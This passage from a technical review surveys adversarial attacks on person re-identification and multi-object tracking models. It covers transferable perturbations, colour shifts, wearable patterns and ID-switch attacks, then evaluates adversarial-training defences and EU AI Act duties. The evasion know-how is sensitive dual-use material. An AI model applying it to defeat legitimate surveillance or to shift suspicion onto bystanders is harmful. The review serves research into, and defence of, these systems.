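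The attacker also needs real photographs. When Yang and colleagues used only computer-generated images of people in both steps of the meta-learning, the attack left the Market-1501 model with 59.6% mAP. This requirement is a small obstacle because the benchmark datasets are widely available.

### What an observer can see

Yang and colleagues varied MetaAttack's budget on the surrogate itself and judged from example images whether the change was visible.

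| Budget | mAP, Market-1501 | mAP, Duke | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 60.6 | not noticeable |
| 2 | 47.3 | 43.8 | not noticeable |
| 4 | 7.5 | 13.8 | not noticeable |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | almost imperceptible |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | noticeable |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | noticeable |

When the target is the surrogate itself, most of the damage comes between perturbation budgets of 2 and 4, well before anyone would notice the change. Perturbations are less effective on a different model, so an attacker without access probably needs the full budget of 8 and cannot go much higher before the change becomes visible.

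Image-quality measurements do not settle what people would notice. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares an altered image with the original and equals 1 if they are identical. Yang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.199 for MisRank on Duke and 0.214 for the additive part of MetaAttack. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* reports 0.951 for MisRank and 0.838 for MetaAttack on the same dataset and at the same budget. The two sets of scores also rank the attacks in opposite orders. The index must have been calculated differently in the two papers, and neither set of scores can replace asking people to look at the pictures.

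### Why colour shifts carry over between models

The colour shift is much weaker than the additive perturbation on the surrogate but much stronger on PCB, probably because of how each one changes pixels. An additive perturbation sets every pixel separately, so it can fit the fine detail of how one network weighs its input, and another network may weigh those pixels differently. A colour shift has to treat all pixels of one colour alike. This rules out most of the patterns that work only on the surrogate, but the shift can still change the colour of a person's clothes, which other re-ID models also use.

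Yang and colleagues chose the colour shift because cameras record colours differently. The learned shift imitates a change of camera, but is optimised to do the most harm.

The colour shift's advantage in the table does not hold in every setting. When Yang and colleagues swapped the roles and attacked IDE with a perturbation made on PCB, the additive part lowered mAP on Market-1501 from 78.2% to 21.2%, while the colour shift lowered it to 29.9%. PCB is a harder target for additive perturbations, since even an attack trained on PCB itself leaves it with 14.7% mAP. Across datasets, with the architecture unchanged, the additive perturbation was usually stronger. The colour shift was more consistent, doing substantial damage in every combination. Combining the two parts is not always best. On PCB, the colour shift alone did more damage than the full MetaAttack, perhaps because the additive part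 uses up some of the perturbation budget to little effect.

If clothing colour is the explanation, a colour shift should do less to a model that cannot rely on colour. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary models learn the colour of clothes, while visible-infrared models, which match daytime colour pictures with infrared pictures taken at night, do not. But the paper's figures for MetaAttack on ordinary models are the same as those published elsewhere for the attack's additive part alone, so its comparison does not appear to test the prediction.

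### Training against several models at once

An attacker can also make a perturbation less dependent on one surrogate by using several. MTGA, the attack in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, trains a generator like MisRank's using three surrogates (an IDE, a PCB and a vision transformer) and images from Duke, CUHK03 and MSMT17. In each round, it draws one model and one dataset for a trial update, and a different model and dataset to check that update. MTGA has the same objective as SMA.

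Two additions make the check harder. In 80% of cases, the program deletes a random fifth of the perturbation's patches, so that the generator cannot depend on one region of the body that a particular surrogate relies on. The model also stores averages and variances to normalise its intermediate values, and the program mixes these with those of another dataset to imitate a model trained on different footage.

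The test covered eight target models built on several underlying networks, including the transformers TransReID and PAT. A generator trained on one IDE model and the Duke dataset lowered their mean mAP on Market-1501 from 76.7% to 45.8%. Drawing models and datasets as described lowered it to 27.2%, deleting patches to 25.5%, and mixing the statistics to 23.3%. Most of this further drop seems to come from the larger supply of models and images, because a version that used the same supply without meta-learning lowered mAP to 27.6%.

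*Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AP-Attack, which adds the vision-language model CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its description similar vectors. In AP-Attack, five small networks convert each pedestrian's picture into stand-ins for words in a fixed sentence about upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. The generator learns to push each stand-in away from its original value and towards the least similar one in the batch, and does the same with the feature from an IDE surrogate.

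The next table compares these attacks by mAP, in per cent, all with a budget of 8. The surrogates were trained on Duke. In the columns for another dataset and for both changes, the targets were trained on Market-1501. MUAP is a 2021 universal perturbation trained with an extra term meant to make it less dependent on one architecture.

| Attack | Another dataset (IDE) | Another model (mean of eight) | Both (mean of eight) | Both, TransReID only |
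|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 86.6 |
| MisRank | 26.9 | 17.5 | 43.1 | 65.2 |
| MUAP | 19.3 | 19.9 | 39.8 | 58.3 |
| MetaAttack, additive part | 4.2 | 49.0 | 59.6 | 80.0 |
| MTGA | 10.8 | 7.7 | 23.3 | 37.9 |
| AP-Attack | 7.6 | 6.9 | 21.2 | 38.0 |

Of these attacks, the additive part of MetaAttack transfers best to another dataset and worst to another model, which agrees with the results of Yang and colleagues. The table does not show whether the newer attacks beat the full MetaAttack, because both newer papers left out its colour shift to compare only additive perturbations. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the full attack lowered a PCB model's score from 76.7% to 22.1% when both the model and the dataset changed, again from Duke to Market-1501. That is close to the newer attacks' averages, though it comes from a single model with the same underlying network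 as the surrogate.

The newer attacks depend less on such resemblance. AP-Attack reduces mAP to 11.1% on the DenseNet-based LSRO and to 22.0% on the ResNet-based BOT. Transformers are more robust, but mainly when the training data also differ. AP-Attack reduces the mAP of a TransReID model trained on Duke from 79.6% to 10.4%, and that of one trained on Market-1501 from 86.6% to 38.0%.

Re-ID models built on CLIP are also vulnerable. Bian and colleagues used AP-Attack to lower the mAP of CLIP-ReID on Market-1501 from 89.6% to 32.7%, and its rank-1 from 95.5% to 40.8%. They had some knowledge of the target, because they had trained AP-Attack with a CLIP-ReID model trained on Duke. MTGA, which had no CLIP model among its surrogates, lowered the same target's mAP to 46.8% and its rank-1 to 53.7%, so the right person still ranked first for slightly more than half of the queries. The MTGA result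 is probably the better estimate for an attacker who has not guessed the type of model.

In all these tests, as in the usual benchmarks, the query images and the target's training images come from the same dataset. MTGA's evaluation also includes models trained on Market-1501 that search pictures from VIPeR, a dataset that neither the attacker nor the target had seen. The mean mAP of the eight models fell from 38.0% to 18.5%. The attack removed about half of the accuracy, compared with 70% in the column for both changes, but the models were much less accurate on VIPeR before the attack.

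### Targets that also use infrared

An attacker may not know whether a system uses only colour pictures. The Modality Unified Attack aims to cover three kinds of system at once: those that compare colour pictures, those that match colour with infrared, and those that combine colour, near-infrared and thermal pictures of each person. Its surrogate is of the last kind and has a separate subnetwork for each type of picture. Bian and colleagues train one generator per type. To imitate visible-infrared models, they also feed colour pictures into the near-infrared subnetwork and near-infrared pictures into the colour one, and push the resulting features away from their originals too.

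On the eight colour models, the attack lowered mean mAP from 76.7% to 33.8%, so covering other kinds of system makes it somewhat weaker than MTGA and AP-Attack. TransReID still had an mAP of 58.0% under the attack. However, the surrogate was trained on a much smaller dataset, with only 201 people.

Attacks designed for colour models had a limited effect on visible-infrared models. Across four of these models, mAP for colour queries fell from 60.1% without an attack to 53.9% under MisRank and 50.6% under MUAP. The Modality Unified Attack lowered it to 45.5%, and an attack designed for visible-infrared systems lowered it to 42.0%. Infrared queries were easier to disrupt, and their mAP fell from 56.4% to 28.8%. The attack was most effective against systems that combine three pictures, where mean mAP fell from 61.4% to 22.9%. But that result comes from only two models, both trained on the same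 dataset as the surrogate, and the attacker had to perturb all three pictures of each person.

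## What has been shown on real cameras and in tracking systems?

All the attacks described so far assume that someone can alter an image's pixels after the camera records them and before the encoder reads them, for instance by breaking into the video network. Su, Li and Gong (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, object that people under surveillance rarely have access to the images of themselves, and often don't know when they are being filmed or by what kind of camera. These people can, however, change their own appearance.

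A printed pattern has to work under conditions that don't affect a digital perturbation. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cloth folds. The pattern looks smaller as the wearer walks away, part of it disappears when they turn, and daylight and video compression change how the rest looks. A pixel change of 8 steps out of 255 would probably be lost, so physical patterns are large and plainly visible, and their designers try to make them pass for decoration. The pattern also appears in both the query and gallery images of the wearer, and these would still match if the pattern shifted all their features in the same way.

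### Patterns worn in front of cameras

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, describe their attack as the first physical one on a deep re-ID model. They dealt with the matching problem by looking for a pattern that affects the feature differently in each camera. This required full access to the model and photographs of the wearer from each camera's viewpoint. Five people wore printed patterns at 14 positions, roughly 4 to 10 metres from one of three campus cameras. Each search had 12 correct matches, all pictures of the wearer from the other cameras.

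The abstract reports a fall in rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%, but these numbers come from different tests. The 87.9% is the model's score on the whole dataset of 30 people. At each of the 14 positions, the score with the pattern and the reported drop add up to 100%, so without the pattern the model apparently found the five people every time. The scores with the pattern average 25.7%, slightly less than the reported 27.1%. On these figures the fall is about 74 points, larger than the 61 points in the abstract.

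The result is also less certain than 100 searches per position suggest. Every rank-1 score is a multiple of 20%, as if each of the five people had counted once. The model never ranked the wearer first at four positions, but did so 80% of the time at another, 8.8 metres away. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to distance and angle, yet the pattern worked better at one more distant position and at another with a steeper angle. They compared wearing the pattern with not wearing it, which does not separate the effect of the optimised design from that of any bold print.

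The same model's rank-1 accuracy was 4.2% when the pattern was pasted digitally onto images not used to design it, so printing and filming seem to have weakened the attack somewhat. Wang and colleagues tested impersonation on another model. The chosen target ranked first in 47.1% of searches on average, ranging from 0% to 80% across positions.

Five years later, Su and colleagues tested patterned clothing against a visible-infrared model, the AGW baseline from the survey by Ye and colleagues. Three people wore the clothes, and the gallery held 20 identities. Rank-1 accuracy fell from between 70% and 85% to zero, and the share of searches with a correct picture in the top five fell from 100% to between 5% and 15%. Su and colleagues made the patterns without any feedback from the target model, so an attacker may not need full access to it. But each rate appears to come from 20 searches, and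 zero correct matches in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The two experiments had eight wearers in total.

More recent work on re-ID has not added to that number. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a network that produces a patch for each picture, but they pasted the patches into image files and left physical tests to future work. Despite the title, their main evasion results come from pictures of pedestrians. The table gives mAP on Market-1501, in per cent. They trained the patch generator against OSNet, a small network designed for re-ID, and did not use the ResNet-50 in training.

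| Patch | OSNet (white-box) | ResNet-50 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 72 |
| Random | 75 | 68 |
| Adversarial | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Natural-looking | 5 | 43 |

Covering part of the picture with a random patch does only modest harm. Making the adversarial patch look natural removes most of its effect on the unseen model, which still ranked the right person first in 87% of searches. The patch's size also affects the result, as a patch a third as large left mAP at about 60%.

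Claudel and colleagues tested impersonation on faces and report 27% success against the face recognition model FaceNet on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity portraits. They count a success when a patched face's similarity to the target passes a threshold, even if the face still matches its own identity better. On average, the patched faces had a similarity of 69% to their own identity and 48% to the target's, so a search that ranks people by similarity would often still have put the right person above the target.

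The evidence from real clothing is stronger for attacks on person detectors than for attacks on re-ID. If the detector misses someone, the re-ID system has no crop to match. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (2025) describes one outfit that, in physical tests, defeated an undefended detector in 96% of cases and nine defended ones in more than 64%. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors for a camouflage design, which its developers also made into clothes. These results make wearable attacks on re-ID more plausible, but an attack on a detector only has to make it miss a person, whereas an attack on re-ID has to make pictures of one person look like pictures of different people.

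### How one bad feature can mislead a tracker

A multi-object tracker follows everyone in a video and gives each person a number that should stay the same from frame to frame. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, explain how a common design does this. For each track, a Kalman filter predicts where the person will be next from their position and speed. The tracker also stores an average of the person's re-ID features, which it updates with the feature $f_t$ from each new frame:

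$$a_t=\alpha\,a_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,f_t .$$

When new boxes arrive, it calculates a cost for every pairing of a track with a box,

$$c=\lambda\,d_{box}+(1-\lambda)\,d_{feat},$$

where $d_{box}$ measures how far the box is from the predicted position and $d_{feat}$ how far its feature is from the stored average. It then chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total cost.

Suppose two people, A and B, cross paths, so position does not separate them and every $d_{box}$ is 0.2. Each person's feature is 0.1 from their own track and 0.5 from the other's. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weighted distances add up to 0.30 for the correct pairing and 0.70 for the swapped one. If an attacker corrupts only A's feature, so that it is 0.6 from A's track and 0.1 from B's, the totals become 0.55 and 0.50, respectively, and the tracker swaps the two people's identity numbers.

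The update then makes the error last. A's track starts to average in B's features, and with $\alpha=0.9$ only 35% of the old average remains after ten frames. Once the two people walk apart, the predicted positions also match each person to the wrong track. If no match is good enough, the track breaks instead, and the person may get a new ID number.

### What attacks on trackers have achieved

Hiding a person for a few frames does little to disrupt tracking, because trackers typically keep a lost track for around 30 frames in case the person reappears. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) therefore erased the target's bounding box and put a false one beside it to lead the track away. Lin and colleagues swapped the tracks of two overlapping pedestrians by changing their features, their boxes or both. The table gives the percentage of attacked tracks that lost their person in FairMOT,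 a tracker that uses re-ID features. The attacker could alter up to 20 frames, except in the last column.

| Dataset | Features only | Boxes only | Both | Both, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 14.4 |
| MOT17 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 14.0 |
| MOT20 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 19.4 |

The full attack needed between four and five frames on average, a fraction of a second of ordinary video. Corrupting the features alone was usually enough, though moving the boxes worked at least as well. In one example, the features of two overlapping people became mixed up even without an attack, presumably because each box contained part of the other person. The attacker needs full access to the tracker and the video, and two people have to overlap. About 80% of tracks met the overlap condition in most scenes, and 90% did in dense crowds.

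Some newer trackers keep a learned vector for each person, covering both appearance and motion, and pass it from frame to frame instead of using a separate re-ID feature. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked this memory with a budget of 8, either by making the vectors unlike their earlier values or by filling the tracker's limited slots with false people. They measured the harm with IDF1, the number of correctly identified detections divided by the average of the true and predicted totals. On the crowded MOT20 videos, the MeMOTR tracker's IDF1 fell from 83.3% to 45.7%, and its rate of identity switches rose more than tenfold. In one example, a single altered frame made the tracker drop everyone, and it began to recover only 15 frames later.

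The effect varied widely between trackers. The attack on memory barely changed MOTRv2's IDF1 on MOT20 (70.1%, compared with 69.6% without an attack), while false people lowered it to 38.9%. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated sound and electromagnetic interference aimed at the camera, but did not test it on a real one. The simulated interference lowered MeMOTR's score only to about 77%. They consider BankTweak, an earlier attack that directly targets stored re-ID features, impractical because the attacker would have to insert noise into the features inside the system.

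Two groups have tried physical attacks. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a printed board that the detector detects as another person, so that the false bounding box can take over the carrier's tracking number. In a demonstration, the number changed within 30 frames, while plain white, plain black and ordinary photographic boards did not change it. The attack worked only when the board was about 0.8 to 4.1 metres from the camera, and mostly at small angles. Many surveillance cameras are much farther than that from the people they film.

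*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who walks in a way that breaks the tracker's assumption of steady movement, causing it to transfer a tracking ID between the attacker and another pedestrian. The attack requires no change to pixels or clothes. With a rooftop camera, it succeeded in 0% to 45% of trials, depending on the tracker, compared with 0% to 14% when people's paths crossed without an attack. Re-ID features helped trackers resist it. For Deep OC-SORT, which uses them, the success rate fell from 45% when the two people dressed alike to 22.5% when they dressed differently. StrongSORT, which also uses them, resisted every rooftop attempt.

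All these experiments track people within one camera's view. Lin and colleagues expect their attack to work on tracking across several cameras too, but they did not test this. Re-ID features matter more in that setting because positions in different views are harder to compare.

### Is there evidence from systems in use?

None of these studies attacked a re-ID system in operation, and there appears to be no public record of anyone else doing so with an adversarial perturbation or pattern. Bedfordshire Police supported the work of Claudel and colleagues, but the experiments used public datasets. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* also describes a research test, of an outfit used against detectors, not re-ID systems.

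The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful evasion looks to the operator like an ordinary missed match or a person who never passed the cameras. Attackers may also have little reason to use an optimised pattern. Many re-ID models rely on clothing, so putting on a different jacket between two cameras may work as well. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reject changing appearance because it would attract a supervisor's attention, but few people would notice someone taking off a coat.

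### A security failure or a protection of privacy?

Su and colleagues describe evading re-ID as exploiting a flaw when a suspect does it to escape the police, and as protection when someone is being traced through a compromised camera system. In the first case, attacked images help to find and repair the flaw. Claudel and colleagues cite earlier work that treats evasion as protection and alters a person's picture in advance so that it matches nobody in the gallery. A low rank-1 score under attack is therefore bad for the operator and good for the person being searched for, and whether it is desirable depends on whether the search is legitimate.

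Impersonation is harder to justify as a way to protect privacy, as are attacks that transfer a suspect's track number to a passer-by, because both shift suspicion onto someone else.

A pattern meant to protect its wearer also has to meet a stricter standard than one meant to show a model's weakness. A pattern that leaves rank-1 accuracy at about 26% exposes a flaw in the model, but the system would still rank the wearer first in about one search in four. Stored footage adds to the risk because the operator can search it again later with a different model.

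### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resistant to outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate, but sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name person re-identification. The closest entry is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A system that searches for a suspect by body shape and gait could fall under this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a system that links anonymous tracks by clothing, because clothes are not a bodily characteristic and the system does not identify anyone.

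The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

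## Why is standard adversarial training not enough?

The usual technical defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the attacked images. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and then adapted it to re-ID. One adapted version leaves the model as vulnerable as before to a white-box attack. Others protect it partly, but all of them make it less accurate on clean images.

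### Adversarial training of a classifier

Bouniot and colleagues start from the form that Madry and others gave the method in 2018. The developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr].$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $y$ is the correct class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget for each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the loss on those perturbed images.

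In practice, the program alternates between attacking images and updating the weights. It takes a batch of images, holds the weights fixed, and runs a gradient attack that raises the loss over several steps. Then it holds the attacked images fixed and updates the weights once to lower the loss on them, using the original labels. Because this update changes the weights slightly, the program computes new perturbations for the next batch.

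For example, suppose a linear classifier with two classes has the score $w\cdot x+b$, and a positive score is correct. The worst perturbation moves every colour value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. With the weights and budget from the earlier weighted-sum example, the score falls by 4.6. An image correctly classified with a score of 3 therefore drops to −1.6 under attack and is misclassified.

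Adversarial training can counter this by raising the score or shrinking the weights. If half of the weights carry little information, setting them to zero halves the largest possible shift to 2.3. The clean score might fall to 2.7, but the attacked score is now 0.4, so the class is correct. The classifier no longer uses cues that were weak but somewhat useful, which is one reason adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images.

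Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. A gradient attack finds a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, and a model trained on weak attacks may fail against strong ones. Strong attacks take time, however. Zhou and colleagues report that one pass through the Market-1501 training images takes a ResNet-50 about 21 seconds in ordinary training and 329 seconds in adversarial training. Over their 120 passes, this increases training time from 41 minutes to 11 hours.

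### From classes to distances

A re-ID developer can use the formula unchanged, because the training images have identity labels and the classifier is still in place. But an attacker at test time changes distances. Metric adversarial training therefore makes the attacked images with a metric attack:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}F(x'),\qquad \min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{id}(\hat{x},y)+L_{tri}(\hat{x})\bigr].$$

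The function $F$ is the attacker's objective, such as FNA's sum of pushes and pulls. This is no longer a true min-max problem, because the attack maximises $F$ while training minimises a different loss. The perturbation that moves a feature furthest may not be the one that raises the training loss most.

### Training on a fixed set of attacked images

Bai and colleagues proposed the earliest version of adversarial training for person re-identification in 2019. They trained a model on clean images, used it to create attacked copies of those images, and trained a new model on both sets. Bouniot and colleagues call this offline adversarial training because the attacked images do not change while the new model trains.

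The defence appeared very effective, raising the ResNet-50 classification model's mAP from 0.37% to 74.14% on attacked gallery images from Market-1501, with a perturbation budget of 5. The model's mAP on clean images fell only slightly, from 77.52% to 76.69%. The defended model also resisted perturbations made on three other networks, with mAP between 70% and 73%, compared with 25% to 39% for the original. A model trained with the triplet loss lost more mAP on clean images, falling from 67.86% to 59.87%.

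However, Bai and colleagues had made these attacked images with the original model, whereas an attacker with access to a defended system would use the defended model. Bouniot and colleagues reproduced the defence in 2020 and found that it gave almost no protection against attacks made this way. The table gives mAP on Market-1501, in per cent, for ResNet-50 classification models with the Euclidean distance and a budget of 5.

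| Training | Clean | Single guide | SMA | FNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02 | 3.20 | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| Offline adversarial | 70.11 | 2.57 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Online, attacked with SMA | 68.08 | 21.67 | 25.92 | 11.77 |
| Online, attacked with FNA | 69.95 | 26.33 | 29.45 | 16.76 |

The offline model is not usefully better than an undefended one under FNA, and it is slightly worse under the other two attacks. It also lost six points on clean images here, far more than Bai and colleagues reported.

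The weighted-sum encoder shows how a model can withstand the old model's perturbations but fail against new ones. Training on the old perturbations can change the weights until only about half of them agree in sign with the old ones, so the effects of those perturbations cancel out. But the new weights may still be as large as the old ones, in which case an attacker who uses their signs gets the full shift of 4.6.

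Testing with perturbations from an undefended model is a poor measure of how well a defence works. Zhou and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that they had trained online with FNA in this way. Its mAP on Market-1501 fell only from 67.20% to 64.01% when the perturbations came from an undefended ResNet-50, and to about 60% when they came from a vision transformer, at a perturbation budget of 8. The model kept 95% of its score in the first case, and Bai and colleagues' offline model kept 97% in their own test. The settings differ, but both defences look nearly complete in these tests, even though only the online one holds up at all against white-box attacks.

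Online training may be enough against an attacker whose only surrogate is an ordinary re-ID model. Zhou and colleagues did not test perturbations made on an adversarially trained surrogate, which might resemble the target more closely.

### GOAT, training against the current model

The online models in the table come from Guide-sampling Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), which Bouniot and colleagues proposed as a replacement. GOAT attacks each batch using the latest version of the model and trains only on the attacked images. If the model only changes the signs of its weights, the next attack uses the new signs, so the loss can stay low only if the model becomes less sensitive to perturbations in general.

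The main obstacle to using a metric attack in adversarial training is its need for guides, the images whose features the attack pushes a picture away from or pulls it towards. FNA needs other pictures of the attacked person as guides, and a random batch may contain none. GOAT therefore draws them from the training set for each image. Its FNA version gives each image four guides to push away from and one to pull towards, which is the furthest image in the batch. Its other version uses SMA, which needs no guides.

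The best GOAT model differs from the offline one in two ways, and the contribution of each can be estimated from the table. SMA and the single-guide attack are about equally strong, so the rise from 0.58% to 11.77% mostly reflects the move to online training, though leaving out the clean images may have contributed. The further rise to 16.76% comes from the guides and the stronger attack. The order is the same on DukeMTMC-reID, where mAP under FNA is 0.13% for the offline model, 8.16% for the SMA-trained model and 14.12% for the FNA-trained model.

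GOAT provides some protection, but not much. FNA still removes three quarters of the best model's mAP on clean images. Results are slightly worse with the cosine distance, which leaves 13.41% on Market-1501. The budget of 5 is also at the low end of what later experiments use.

### Two later versions

Wei, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy*, kept online training but varied the perturbation budget of the training attack, a method known as DAS. Varying the budget could help because a model trained against attacks of only one strength may not be robust to attacks of other strengths.

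Zhou and colleagues compare DAS with the training method of Bouniot and colleagues, using a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 and 16-step attacks. With an attack budget of 8, DAS raised mAP from 8.57% to 12.70% under FNA and from 22.85% to 32.14% under SMA, while accuracy on clean images stayed just under 70%. At the same budget, FNA still prevented a correct first result for three in four queries with DAS. Raising the budget to 10 reduced mAP under FNA to 7.25% with DAS and 4.37% with the method of Bouniot and colleagues.

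*RobusTReID* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a defence for vision transformers, changes the network as well as the training. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. The network adds to each token a positional embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and typically uses one extra token to collect information about the whole image. *RobusTReID* gives attacked images their own extra token and positional embeddings, so the network builds their features along a separate path.

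The network stores these additional low-rank embeddings as the product of two thin matrices. With 128 patches and 768 numbers per token, a full set of embeddings has 98,304 entries, while a rank-8 version needs only 7,168. The second path therefore adds few parameters and probably also stays close to the first. During training, the program computes the perturbation on the main path and then trains all paths on clean and attacked images together.

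Separate paths could reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy on clean images, because a single path has to compromise between the two. Zhang and colleagues claim better robustness against several types of attack without an obvious loss on clean images. But a surveillance system receives images without labels showing which have been altered, so the design has to produce good features without being given the correct path for each image.

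### Is the missing robustness in the discarded classifier?

One explanation for the remaining weakness, specific to re-ID, is that developers discard the classifier after training. Adversarial training adjusts the encoder and the classifier together, so part of the robustness may depend on the classifier and be lost when it is removed.

For example, suppose each feature has two entries, the classifier uses only the first, and the attacker can change only the second. A query has the feature (1.0, 0.0), another picture of the same person has (0.9, 0.1), and a stranger has (0.6, 0.9). The attack moves the query to (1.0, 0.8). The classifier's output does not change, so training has nothing to correct. But the ranking uses Euclidean distance, which counts both entries equally. The distance to the correct match rises from 0.14 to 0.71 and the distance to the stranger falls from 0.98 to 0.41, so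 the stranger now ranks first.

Zhou and colleagues tested the explanation with image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They gave two networks standard adversarial training, froze the encoders, and retrained only the classifiers on clean images. For ResNet-18, accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 87.3% to 88.1%. For ResNet-50, accuracy under attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%. This fits the example, because training on clean images does not discourage a classifier from using an entry that is useful but easy to attack.

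The fall in robustness that Zhou and colleagues call significant is only about three points. The model kept about 94% of its accuracy under attack with a classifier trained only on unattacked images, so most of the robustness was in the encoder. However, the test replaced one classifier with another for the same ten classes. Re-ID uses a distance between features instead of a classifier, and the people in the test are not in the training data, so the loss could be larger, but nobody has measured it.

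Their re-ID experiments address more directly the practical question of whether the training attack should target classes or distances. They trained one ResNet-50 on attacks against the class and another on FNA, and compared them at a budget of 8. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Attack at test time | Market-1501, trained on class attacks | Market-1501, trained on FNA | Duke, trained on class attacks | Duke, trained on FNA |
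|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.24 | 67.20 | 53.60 | 54.47 |
| Single guide | 27.86 | 33.97 | 26.48 | 27.04 |
| SMA | 36.32 | 45.38 | 33.40 | 40.40 |
| FNA | 26.18 | 28.38 | 22.34 | 23.76 |

Metric adversarial training was better in every row, by seven to nine points under SMA. The gain under FNA was only 2.2 points on Market-1501 and 1.4 on Duke, though we would expect it to be largest there because FNA was the attack used in training. If the main problem were that class attacks target the wrong quantity, switching to the right one should have helped much more.

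Training on class attacks also works surprisingly well, raising mAP under FNA on Market-1501 from 0.20% to 26.18%. A likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues also train all their models with the triplet loss, which pulls the attacked pictures of one person together even when the perturbation targets a class.

Zhou and colleagues take the comparison as evidence about the missing classifier, but both models lose their classifier before the test. It shows that the choice of training attack matters somewhat. How much robustness disappears with the classifier remains an open question. (Their model trained on FNA also scores far higher than the 8.57% they list for the method of Bouniot and colleagues, so numbers are best compared within one set of experiments.)

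### New people and unfamiliar attacks

Re-ID models are tested on people who were not in the training set, so the encoder might keep features stable for the people it was trained on but not for new people. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes robust re-ID harder than robust classification.

A direct test would apply the same attack to new pictures of people in the training set and to pictures of people outside it, then compare the results. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other. The next table shows their ResNet-50 trained on FNA, with an attack budget of 8 at test time. The last two columns show mAP under attack, followed by its share of the clean mAP, both as percentages.

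| Training data | Test data | Clean mAP | Under FNA | Under SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 67.20 | 28.38 (42%) | 45.38 (68%) |
| Duke | Market-1501 | 19.54 | 6.27 (32%) | 13.32 (68%) |
| Duke | Duke | 54.47 | 23.76 (44%) | 40.40 (74%) |
| Market-1501 | Duke | 16.51 | 4.47 (27%) | 10.77 (65%) |

Most of the drop in accuracy between datasets comes from the models' poor performance on clean images, not from the attack. Under FNA, the models also keep a smaller share of their clean accuracy, so some of their robustness depends on the training data. Under SMA, that share hardly changes on Market-1501. These experiments change the cameras, lighting and people all at once, and the people in the test set are new even when the training and test sets come from the same dataset. The effect of new people on robustness has therefore been argued but not measured.

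A model may also overfit to the attack it was trained on. Bouniot and colleagues tested the two GOAT models, one trained on SMA and the other on FNA, against both attacks. The FNA-trained model did better even under SMA, with 29.45% mAP compared with 25.92% on Market-1501, and 28.59% compared with 23.59% on Duke. The SMA-trained model would have done best under SMA if each model had learned to resist only its own attack. The FNA-trained model was also better under the single-guide attack, which neither model had trained on.

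This is evidence against narrow overfitting to one metric attack. But all three attacks follow gradients of a distance and can change each pixel separately. Results on them provide little evidence about robustness to colour shifts, printed patterns or larger budgets, which is one reason Yang and colleagues train against universal attacks. The budget matters even for a familiar attack. Zhou and colleagues generate training attacks with a budget of 5 and eight steps, and test with budgets of 8 and 10, using 16 steps. Raising the test budget from 8 to 10 lowers the FNA-trained model's mAP on Market-1501 from 28.38% to 22.02%, a larger change than that between training on classes and training on distances.

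### Uneven and repetitive training images

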